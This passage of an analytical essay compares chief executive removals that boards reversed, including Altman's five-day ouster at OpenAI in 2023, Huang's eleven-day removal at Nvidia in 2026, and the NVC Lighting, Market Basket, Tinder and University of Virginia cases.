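Both founders formally agreed to leave, so perhaps nobody overrode their voting control. Someone close to Neumann told Franklin and colleagues that he had become convinced the change was best for the company. Florian thought the board had made Neumann see that leaving was in his own economic interest. Amy Borrus of the Council of Institutional Investors called Neumann's package "a king's ransom" for mismanagement, according to the Daily Herald. Uber described Kalanick's resignation as his own decision.

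The order of events in Neumann's case helps separate the two explanations. He gave up the job and his voting majority in September, and Fortune's (2019) report of the terms mentioned no payment to him. SoftBank agreed to pay him large sums in October, when it wanted his remaining votes and his board seat. He may have expected to profit from any rescue, but the available evidence suggests that he lost the job because WeWork needed cash.

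The October deal fits Hart's model well, in which a founder who can block a change gets paid to accept it. Neumann still had close to half the votes, and SoftBank had more than $10 billion invested in a company that was about to run out of money. A long fight could have cost SoftBank nearly all of that investment.

It is harder to tell whether Neumann was persuaded to leave or forced out. He owned more than a fifth of WeWork, and his shares would be worth nothing if it collapsed. That could convince him to leave without being outvoted, but it would do so because someone else had the money WeWork needed. His agreement therefore doesn't rule out that SoftBank forced him out.

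Kalanick, by contrast, is not known to have been paid to resign. He sold shares to SoftBank for $1.4 billion seven months later, at a price also open to other shareholders. Benchmark's complaint suggests that he gave up the job but kept his board seats so that he could return. If so, he overestimated how much the seats would help him once Uber had another chief executive and the other shareholders wanted SoftBank's money.

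Both departures meet the definition of a forced resignation, but neither founder used his formal power to try to stay. Kalanick resigned within hours of getting the letter, and Neumann voted against himself. It is unclear what would have happened if Neumann had dismissed the board in September and dared SoftBank to let WeWork fail. At a company with plenty of cash, a founder with Neumann's votes could probably have stayed.

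## OpenAI in 2023: a removal reversed in five days

Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive five days after the board dismissed him, although he owned no shares in the company and could not outvote the directors. Kalanick and Neumann had much more formal power than most founders, but neither got his job back.

Many details of those five days became public only because Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued Altman and OpenAI for allegedly abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. Lawyers questioned most of the people involved under oath in 2025, and a jury heard the case in April and May 2026. The witnesses were recalling events about two years old, and several had money or a reputation at stake. Their text messages from the time are better evidence because they wrote them before they knew the outcome.

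### The four directors

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research center; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, which cut the board from nine members to six, so four votes became a majority.

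The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted in the deposition that he had believed what she told him without checking it with the other people involved.

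McCauley confirmed six incidents that had influenced the directors, according to deposition extracts in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026). In one, Altman did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In another, he allegedly misreported the legal department's advice on whether a new model needed a safety review. Toner described a pattern of behavior with "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Altman told the jury that he was honest and that he disagreed with the testimony against him.

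On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Field (2026) describes the document, a trial exhibit, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

### From Friday to Sunday

The directors told Altman of his removal in a video call around noon on Friday. In a short public statement, they wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no example. They also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers left too. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its head, Satya Nadella, testified that he had known nothing in advance (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

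By Saturday the directors were considering very different options. Press reports that weekend said they had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return. They also talked to OpenAI's rival Anthropic about a merger and discussed giving the top job to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Toner testified that this was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever opposed it, and recalled that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

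On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was trying to bring him back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, starting that day. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept a new arrangement, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work and they had to prepare a "plan b". When Altman asked how things were going, Murati replied, "Directionally very bad." The directors had explained to her why he couldn't be chief executive, and they wanted somebody new in place that night. Altman offered to walk away if that would help.

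The board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. OpenAI had now had three chief executives in three days.

### The staff letter and the settlement

Microsoft responded by hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit, and Nadella offered to take on everyone else at OpenAI. On Monday about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, signed a letter threatening to quit and join the new unit unless the board resigned. (Field puts the number of signatures at more than 750.) Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologized for his part in the removal.

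That morning Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked whether it was for real this time. She thought it was, because Sutskever had signed.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday, November 22. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an inquiry into his conduct.

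### Why Sutskever and Murati wanted him back

Sutskever said in his deposition and at the trial that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. According to the Observer, he told the court that the change was a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. He had badly misjudged the staff. He said in the deposition that he had not expected them to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

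Sutskever may also have had a financial motive. While Microsoft was discussing hiring OpenAI's staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Heath infers that Sutskever had about $4 billion at stake. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares.

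The $4 billion figure is uncertain because it comes from a single text message. Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That is less than twice the $4 billion, though OpenAI's valuation had risen about tenfold since 2023. He may have sold shares or seen his holding diluted, or the original figure may have been too high. Either way, he stood to lose a fortune if the company collapsed. He had also spent eight years building it, so he could have wanted to save it for that reason alone.

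Murati's behavior is harder to understand. In September 2022 she had written Altman a list of complaints about how he managed the company. She testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Yet she began working for his return almost as soon as the board dismissed him. She said she did so because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process people could trust (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026).

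The two positions are compatible. Murati said her complaints were entirely about management, and someone can want a boss to behave better without wanting the company to lose him. Toner, less charitably, testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

### Why the other three directors gave way

With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. They could have voted to keep Shear, but their reasons for not doing so are less clear.

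The threat of a walkout does not seem to have been enough to sway the board on Sunday. Murati told Altman that the staff letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She said they only wanted to keep him away from AGI (artificial general intelligence, a future AI at least as capable as people). Sutskever recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which they said was inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Both descriptions come from people who ended up on the opposite side from Toner, but they fit the earlier suggestion that directors of a nonprofit might accept a large financial loss for the sake of its mission.

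Microsoft's offer gave the board much less reason to hold out. If the staff moved, Altman would be leading many of the same researchers at a company OpenAI's board had no power over. Directors whose main aim was to keep him away from AGI would have wrecked OpenAI without achieving that aim. This is an inference from the situation the three directors faced, not from their testimony.

Toner said that a lawyer for OpenAI had also pressured her directly to reverse the decision (Fortune, 2023). The directors won concessions in return for giving way. On Sunday Altman had been holding out for better terms than D'Angelo could get the board to offer, but by Tuesday he had accepted an inquiry, the loss of his board seat and D'Angelo staying on the board.

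### Employees' shares

When the board removed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. His removal put the sale in doubt. According to press reports, Thrive was among the investors pushing for his return, so employees had reason to think the sale depended on it. The sale went ahead after he came back.

If current employees had held all of the $25 billion in Lightcap's estimate, the average would have been about $32 million each. The typical holding must have been far smaller, because founders and early employees usually own most of the staff's shares, and some people had joined only recently. Engineers hired that autumn may have had little to sell, but the letter could not have reached 97% unless such people signed too.

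Financial self-interest also doesn't explain why the staff insisted on Altman. As shareholders, they needed only a stable company and a willing buyer. If Thrive and Microsoft had endorsed Shear on Monday morning, employees would have had the same financial reason to accept him. The investors' support for Altman turned the employees' concern for their shares into pressure on the board.

### Microsoft's offer

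Nadella testified that he had feared a mass departure from OpenAI and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft would keep working with the same people whether they were at OpenAI or Microsoft, so he could accept either outcome. He also made it clear in public that he wanted changes in how OpenAI's board operated, telling an interviewer that Monday that "surprises are bad" (Fortune, 2023).

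Employees had some reason to believe the offer. Microsoft had the computers, and according to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, a 2023 agreement gave it rights to use all of OpenAI's technology short of AGI. Researchers who moved might therefore have continued much of the same work, which a new startup founded by Altman could not have promised.

The weak point of Microsoft's plan was compensating the staff for their shares. Doing so in full would have cost $25 billion or more, about twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Lightcap's text shows that people were working out the cost, but not that Microsoft had agreed to pay it. Nobody found out whether it would, because Altman returned and Microsoft never used the plan, as The American Bazaar notes. But in the earlier staff example, even an offer that employees only half believed made a walkout easier to start.

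Microsoft's offer can't have started the revolt, because Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday and hundreds of employees were posting hearts in support of Altman's return over the weekend. Sutskever told the court that he had mostly stayed off the internet that weekend and had not known about Microsoft's plan at first. But the letter he signed mentioned the new Microsoft unit, so he presumably knew by then that the staff could move there.

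Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff probably made the revolt much bigger. At Uber, where nobody had offered the staff jobs, about 7% of employees signed the petition. But Kalanick had also just been through months of scandal, so the whole difference can't be credited to Microsoft.

### Loyalty and pressure to sign

The four resignations on Friday are the best evidence of personal loyalty, because those people left before they had another job and before anyone knew whether Altman would return. After Shear's appointment, dozens more announced that they were resigning, but Microsoft was stepping in by then, so their decisions show less about how much they would have given up for Altman.

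The letter is weaker evidence of support for Altman than the 97% signing rate suggests. The signers criticized how the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman, and objected that the board had then replaced Murati. An employee could agree with these complaints without admiring Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed, even though they had supplied much of the case against him.

Some employees may also have felt they had to sign. In a May 2024 interview, covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Toner had lost her board seat partly because of the letter, so she had an interest in casting doubt on it. But the circumstances make some pressure likely. The first person listed on the letter had been running the company the day before, and Altman had texted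 Murati to ask whether it was time to send the letter to the board. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who refused would stand out, and might soon be working for Altman again.

Pressure of this kind could explain many of the later signatures, but it does not explain the first few hundred well. On Sunday the board was insisting that Altman would not return and had just appointed somebody else, so an employee thinking only of their own safety might have kept quiet. Nobody can say how many people signed out of devotion, fear or worry about their shares, and many probably had more than one reason. Their reasons made little difference to the directors, as long as the directors believed the signers would leave.

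### The missing explanation

The board explained the removal in one sentence, without examples. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors and wondered whether jealousy was involved. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft had first worried that Altman might have done something like commit fraud. An internal OpenAI memo soon ruled out "malfeasance", which would most easily have justified such an abrupt dismissal. On Sunday the directors told the staff that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no examples.

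The directors would have struggled to explain the removal better in a weekend. Their case rested on a series of incidents, each of which Altman could dispute, and much of the evidence came from Murati. They wanted her to vouch for the decision. According to Toner, Murati said she would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and she showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. The directors had also not heard Altman's or Brockman's side before acting, as Toner acknowledged in testimony that Field and Lopatto covered. If the directors had published their evidence, they would have invited an argument about facts they had not fully checked.

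The directors' silence certainly lost them support. Murati cited the lack of transparency as one reason she wanted Altman back, and the staff complained about the process in their letter. It is much less certain that a full explanation would have made the removal hold. Toner made many of the allegations public in 2024, and witnesses repeated them under oath in 2026, but Altman kept his job both times. That is weak evidence about 2023, because by then he had a friendlier board and OpenAI was worth far more. In 2023, staff might have reacted differently because the allegations would have been new to them and no settlement was yet in place.

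### Two replacements in three days

Sutskever had spent a year thinking about removing Altman, but the directors had no permanent successor ready when they removed him. Sutskever said in his deposition that they had rushed the process because they were inexperienced. The interim chief executive they chose wanted Altman back. Two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned the job down before Shear took it, and Amodei wasn't available.

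Shear had no time to win anyone over. Murati described him to Altman that night as a "rando twitch guy", and within hours nearly everyone he was meant to lead had threatened to leave. Even Shear was not defending Altman's dismissal, and he promised to investigate how the board had come to that decision.

A respected successor willing to defend the removal would have given undecided employees a reason to wait. Murati came closest, since the staff knew her and objected when the board replaced her. But the lack of a successor cannot by itself explain the reversal, because Uber had no one ready in June 2017 either and Kalanick did not get his job back.

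### What the board's decision still changed

Altman returned as chief executive but ran OpenAI for more than three months without a seat on its board. During that time, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo could have dismissed him again.

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the inquiry that Altman had agreed to, and Taylor and Summers supervised it. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board that month, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

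The lawyers' conclusion that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to remove him does not mean that the directors had no right to do so, or that their account of his behavior was wrong. OpenAI did not publish a written report, so outsiders cannot check what the lawyers found.

Former directors disagreed about how far to trust the process. McCauley said in her deposition that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board. Sutskever said he had no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers. According to Robertson and colleagues, Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal and has children with Musk, testified that her greatest concern was that the law firm had not told the public what really happened.

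### Where they are three years later

Sutskever and Murati, who had both helped to bring Altman back, left OpenAI within a year of his return. Sutskever left in May 2024 and started another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. He said he had a new idea that suited a new company better. Murati left in September 2024 and then founded Thinking Machines Lab, which she still ran when the court heard her testimony in May 2026 (Futurism's *Under Oath*). She testified that the problems with Altman's management had continued after his return.

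Only one of the four directors who signed the dismissal, D'Angelo, kept his seat in the settlement. Toner and McCauley never returned to the board. Summers resigned in November 2025, after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Taylor was still chairman and Brockman still president in May 2026.

Musk's lawsuit was the most serious later threat to Altman's position, because Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether the witnesses who called Altman dishonest were right. As of December 2026, three years after the dismissal, Altman is still OpenAI's chief executive.

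## Nvidia in 2026 and other removals reversed within a year

Boards other than OpenAI's have also reinstated a leader soon after removing them. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, lost the job of chief executive and got it back eleven days later. In earlier years, a Chinese lighting manufacturer, an American supermarket chain, a dating app and a public university each reversed a removal within a year. Two of these five leaders had not founded the organizations they ran, so something other than being a founder must have helped them return. Because all five returned, the cases show how boards come to reverse a removal, but not how often they do.

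### Whether Nvidia's board forced Huang out

Huang had run Nvidia for 33 years. On Sunday, November 8, 2026, the board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, and Nvidia announced that the board had confidence in him. It withdrew its support within days, after what Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026) describes as an admitted affair with a suspected Chinese spy and a reported one with an Nvidia executive.

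On November 12 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned from the company and the board. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and the director Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. Hanson reports in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* that Jones later told investors Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after disclosing behavior that broke the company's code of conduct.

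Most of the other evidence suggests that the directors forced Huang out. The Wall Street Journal had reported on November 11 that Nvidia was preparing to remove him, and the board met late that night to consider it. A majority of the 11 directors could dismiss him without giving a reason, and he owned only about 3.6% of the shares (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang’s fate hangs on Nvidia’s board after overnight meeting*). Bloomberg reports that the meeting left him with no choice but to resign. Five days later he offered to come back, which people who leave willingly seldom do.

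There is some evidence on the other side. Bloomberg's source thought Huang had given up by the end. President Donald Trump had urged him to stay before the board accepted his resignation, according to a New York Times report summarized in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang’s Resignation* (2026). Perhaps he could have made the directors vote and won. But people who expect to lose such a vote often resign first, and this looks like a forced resignation. (At 63 he was too old for the age test in Parrino's rule, so a researcher using that rule would have to rely on the newspaper reports.)

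Bloomberg describes most of the directors as long-time investors, business partners and friends of Huang, who acted only after Nvidia's general counsel told them they had to. The removal did not hold, though removals by friendly directors might be expected to hold more often. One possible reason is that friendly directors are also easier to persuade to change their minds.

### What changed in six days

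On Tuesday, November 17, hours after Huang's offer, Jones opened a call with investors by ruling out Huang's return. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026), he said recruiters were already looking for a permanent chief executive. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Huang a 9% chance of becoming the next chief executive. The favorite, at 25%, was Rene Haas, the head of the chip company Arm. On Monday, November 23, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang.

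Much of the pressure on the board began before Jones refused. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huang's allies began lobbying within hours of his resignation. They included Travis Kalanick, who never got his own job back at Uber. An open letter eventually collected more than 178,000 signatures, but nobody had verified them, and most of the signers can't have worked at Nvidia.

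Thousands of employees also called for Huang's reinstatement on an internal forum, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Broken and shattered’ Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang surrendered during resignation meeting*. They are not known to have threatened to leave, and no other company had offered to hire them all, whereas Microsoft had made that offer to OpenAI's staff. In this respect the campaign was more like the Uber petition than the OpenAI letter. Kress told investors that her team was coping, and one analyst, Anshel Sag, expected Huang's departure to have no near-term effect.

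Unlike WeWork, Nvidia was also in no danger of running out of money. Its revenue had more than doubled to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, and it forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, above analysts' expectations.

The most important changes after November 17 were a further fall in the share price and direct intervention by the US government.

### How much of the share price was about Huang

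Nvidia's shares opened 12 to 14% lower on the day Huang resigned, which is a reasonable first estimate of what investors thought his departure would cost. But the shares had already dropped more than 8% the evening before, when investors learned that he might go. Counting that drop, Nvidia had lost roughly $600 billion in value since the investigation began. Some of this loss probably reflected fear that the investigators would find something that would hurt the company whether or not he stayed.

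AI shares were already falling before the investigation. AsiaOne notes that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had made investors worry about tougher scrutiny and slower construction of data centers. Peck (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, attributes too much of the wider market's fall to Huang's removal.

Investors did not object at once when Jones ruled out a return. The shares rose 4.5% after hours on November 17, helped by the strong forecast, so the directors could reasonably have thought the worst was over. But shares in Nvidia and other AI companies fell sharply later that week (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

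Nvidia's shares were up about 30% before trading opened on the day of Huang's return, and later 36%, according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia followed unprecedented intervention by Trump* (2026). This rise is better evidence of his value to investors than the slump, because his reinstatement was clearly the day's main news about the company. But a rise of about 16% would have undone the first day's 14% fall, so some of the rest was probably a recovery from the later sell-off.

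Investors had also just learned that the government did not consider Huang a security risk and wanted Nvidia to succeed. Nvidia needs export licenses, so the government's support matters a great deal and would have had some value under any chief executive.

When the directors made Huang leave, they knew he was important but could not have known how the shares would behave without him. They learned more about this every trading day, and what they learned kept making his return more attractive. In Hart and Moore's bargaining model, by contrast, nobody learns anything new after a dismissal.

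### Trump's intervention

*Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump worried that losing Huang was dragging down the stock market and that a Chinese company might hire him. Trump also held Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside managers control his portfolio.

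On the weekend of November 21, Vice President JD Vance spoke privately with Huang and worked to get the board assurances that the administration did not see Huang as a threat to national security and that he was not facing criminal charges. Stanciuc attributes this account to the New York Times. Trump told the Times that he had first checked with the attorney general and the intelligence chief. Semafor reported that Trump himself dialed into a board meeting, according to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*.

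The assurances helped because the directors would have looked reckless if they had taken Huang back and prosecutors had then charged him, and only the government could tell them how likely charges were. Nvidia said in its announcement that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident he posed no security risk. The board was also now satisfied with his candor, which OpenAI's directors had found lacking in Altman.

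Trump had no legal power over Nvidia's directors, but they had reasons to fear annoying him. The American government had just tightened the rules for shipping chips to Southeast Asia, and several government investigations into the company were under way. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia the week before he helped to persuade the board. No explicit threat is known, but the directors may have been swayed without one.

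Trump said of the directors, "I convinced them." His word alone would not prove it, because he likes to take credit for a rising stock market, but The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* also treats his role as decisive, after shareholders, staff and technology executives had spent days asking for Huang's return. Trump said the fall in the shares had made the directors much easier to persuade than they had been a week and a half earlier. Plausibly, the falling price made them want to reverse the decision and the government made it safe to do so. It is much harder to say whether either would have been enough alone.

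Huang's case also shows that giving a specific reason may not be enough to make a removal hold. Unlike OpenAI's board, Nvidia's gave a reason that everyone could understand, and Huang had admitted much of it. But the reason was not about how well he ran the company, so investors could fully accept it and still want him back. The complaints against Kalanick, by contrast, were largely about how he had managed Uber.

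### Nvidia's board after the return

The directors lost much of their authority by holding out for eleven days. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026) argues that they did little to counter Huang and his friends. Huamani and Chan's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) reports that some governance experts called on them to resign.

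The board kept some checks on Huang. Jones remained chair and the investigation continued. Nvidia began looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee. A new committee of independent directors now oversees export controls and national security. Kress, whom Huang's allies had kept out of the talks, went back to being only chief financial officer.

On December 1, *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up* (Pritchard, 2026) relayed a Semafor report that Nvidia may add or replace directors. If the directors who removed Huang leave, the settlement will look more like OpenAI's, where three of the four who signed Altman's dismissal lost their seats. Huang has been back for less than two weeks, so it is too early to learn from his second term how long reinstated founders last.

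### NVC Lighting: a boycott by dealers

Wu Changjiang started NVC Lighting in southern China in 1998 with two former classmates. In 2005 they fell out with him and he agreed to sell his share for 80 million yuan. Within days NVC's dealers gathered at the company and backed Wu, and the partners left instead, taking 80 million yuan each. Paying them left the company short of cash, so Wu turned to outside investors, including the venture capital firm SAIF Partners.

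NVC listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2010. On May 25, 2012, it announced that Wu had resigned as chairman and chief executive for personal reasons. Andrew Yan of SAIF became chairman, and the new chief executive came from Schneider Electric, a French company that had bought about 9% of NVC the year before. Wu soon claimed that Yan had asked him to resign. Yan said that Wu could return if he explained his involvement in an official investigation, addressed his private business dealings with NVC and respected the board's decisions. Setting these conditions suggests that Yan did not see the departure as Wu's own choice, so the resignation was probably forced.

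In July, workers at NVC's plants went on strike and dealers stopped placing orders. They wanted Wu back and Schneider out. Some suppliers then stopped deliveries.

The dealers were probably the board's biggest problem. NVC sold its lamps through a network of regional distributors that Wu had built over many years, and a new chief executive could not replace them quickly. Boycotting NVC also cost the dealers less than striking cost its workers, because a striker loses wages from the first day, while a dealer can sell existing stock for some weeks and then switch to another manufacturer. In terms of the staff example, the dealers already had a fairly good outside option, so nobody had to make them an offer.

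The board held out for most of the summer, and the company lost production and orders as a result. In September the board put Wu in charge of a committee that ran the company day to day, and in January 2013 it made him chief executive again. He had been out of the job for a little under eight months, so this counts as a quick reversal, though much slower than Huang's or Altman's.

### Market Basket: an heir who bought control

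Market Basket is a New England supermarket chain owned by the Demoulas family. In 2014 it had 71 stores and about 25,000 employees. Arthur T. Demoulas, its chief executive since 2008, was a grandson of the founders. His side of the family owned 49.5% of the shares, and the side led by his cousin and rival, Arthur S. Demoulas, owned 50.5%. A relative by marriage had switched sides in 2013, which gave Arthur S. control of the board.

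Market Basket's board dismissed Arthur T. on June 23, 2014 and appointed two outsiders as joint chief executives. In July warehouse workers and drivers stopped supplying the stores. The company fired eight of the protest's organizers, which made the others angrier. Store employees mostly kept coming to work but joined the campaign, and customers shopped at competitors and taped the receipts to Market Basket's windows.

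Employees acted out of financial interest as well as loyalty. Under Arthur T. the company had paid generous bonuses and put money into a profit-sharing plan for their retirement, and employees feared that his cousin would take more cash out of the business or sell it. They had no union and no other employer offering to take them all. But they could do damage without resigning, because a supermarket without deliveries runs out of fresh food within days. It therefore took fewer people to stop the business than at a company whose staff can only threaten to leave.

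Within weeks the stores had lost most of their sales. Waiting for the protesters to run out of money would have meant more heavy losses for the owners behind the board. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire, whose states had many of the stores, helped the two sides negotiate. On August 27 Arthur S.'s side agreed to sell its 50.5% to Arthur T.'s side for more than $1.5 billion, and Arthur T. returned to work at once, 65 days after his dismissal.

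Arthur T. borrowed much of the purchase money, and the lenders and relatives who financed him were the rich backers that the founder in Hart's example lacked. The protest helped by making the owners keen to sell. Arthur T. was not a founder, so his case does not count as a founder's removal, but it shows that staff will fight hard for a leader who did not start the company.

### Tinder: a successor who lasted five months

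Sean Rad, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, had very little formal power because the media company IAC owned most of Tinder, which had grown out of an IAC incubator. In 2014 a former executive, Whitney Wolfe, sued Tinder and its parent companies for sexual harassment and discrimination, mainly over another co-founder's conduct. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. That November Rad announced that IAC would replace him as chief executive but that he would stay until it found a successor.

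Chris Payne, who had worked at eBay and Microsoft, became Tinder's chief executive in March 2015. Rad remained president and kept working on the product. In August Payne left and Rad became chief executive again. The board said Payne was not the right person for the company in the long run.

The board reversed the removal because the successor had not worked out and the founder was still at the company. Neither the staff nor the users had revolted, and the board lost little by waiting except the five months it spent with a chief executive it then replaced. The founder's return was much like the delayed returns at Apple and Twitter, but faster. Appointing a permanent successor therefore doesn't guarantee that a removal will hold, particularly if the founder works alongside that person.

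Rad returned to the job five months after Payne arrived and nine months after his removal was announced, so the reversal came within a year by either measure.

### The University of Virginia: a nonprofit without a founder

Teresa Sullivan became president of the University of Virginia in 2010. On June 10, 2012, the university announced that she would resign that August. Helen Dragas, who headed the governing board, and her deputy had told Sullivan that they had the votes to remove her. Dragas cited a difference of philosophy and thought the university was moving too slowly, for instance in online teaching. The full board had not met to discuss the decision.

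Professors, students, deans and alumni protested, and some donors threatened to withhold money. The faculty senate declared no confidence in the board. At first the board went ahead and named a business school dean as interim president, but Dragas's deputy resigned the same day.

The decisive pressure probably came from the governor of Virginia, Bob McDonnell, who appointed the board's members. On June 22 he told them to settle the matter at their next meeting or he would ask all of them to resign. He did not tell them which way to vote. On June 26 the board unanimously reinstated Sullivan. She had never left office, because her resignation had not yet taken effect.

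In both the Sullivan and OpenAI cases, a few members of a nonprofit board acted quickly, gave a vague explanation and were surprised by the reaction. But Sullivan had been at the university for less than two years, so loyalty to a founder can hardly explain her support. Many of her supporters objected mainly to how the board had treated her, and some of OpenAI's staff may have objected to Altman's removal for the same reason.

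As governor, McDonnell could replace the members of the university's board, a formal power that Trump lacked at Nvidia. The university's board was therefore less independent than OpenAI's, which answered to no outsider. McDonnell could also end the dispute without the walkout that OpenAI's directors had to fear.

### How long the reinstated leaders lasted

| Leader | Time out of the top job | Second term | How it ended |
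|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Changjiang, NVC Lighting | Just under 8 months | 19 months | Board dismissed him in August 2014 |
| Arthur T. Demoulas, Market Basket | 65 days | Almost 11 years | Board suspended him in May 2025 and dismissed him in September |
| Sean Rad, Tinder | 5 months | 16 months | Parent company replaced him in December 2016 |
| Teresa Sullivan, University of Virginia | None (reinstated after 16 days) | 6 years | Stepped down in 2018 |
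| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 11 days | Since November 23, 2026 | Still in office |

Wu was removed a second time by a man he had brought in as an ally. In December 2012, while regaining control of NVC, Wu sold most of his shares to Elec-Tech, another Chinese manufacturer. Its head, Wang Donglei, later became NVC's chairman. On August 8, 2014, the board dismissed Wu, accusing him of licensing the NVC brand to other companies without permission. Shareholders then voted him off the board. Scuffles broke out at the company's offices and some production stopped, but this time many of the dealers sided with Wang. In December 2016, a court sentenced Wu to 14 years in prison for misappropriating funds and embezzlement.

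Demoulas also lost the support of his three sisters, who had helped him return in 2014 and by 2025 held a majority of the shares. The directors complained that he resisted their oversight and would not cooperate on budgets or succession planning. He wanted his children to succeed him. The board suspended him on May 28, 2025, alleging that he was planning another work stoppage, which he denied. It dismissed him on September 9, after mediation failed.

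Employees did not revolt that summer as they had in 2014, and the stores stayed open and stocked. The directors had suspended several of his close colleagues at the same time, so some of the most likely organizers were already away from work. The directors also promised to keep the bonuses and the profit-sharing plan, which gave the staff one less reason to follow him. Employees who had fought his cousin in 2014 may have found it harder to see his sisters as the enemy.

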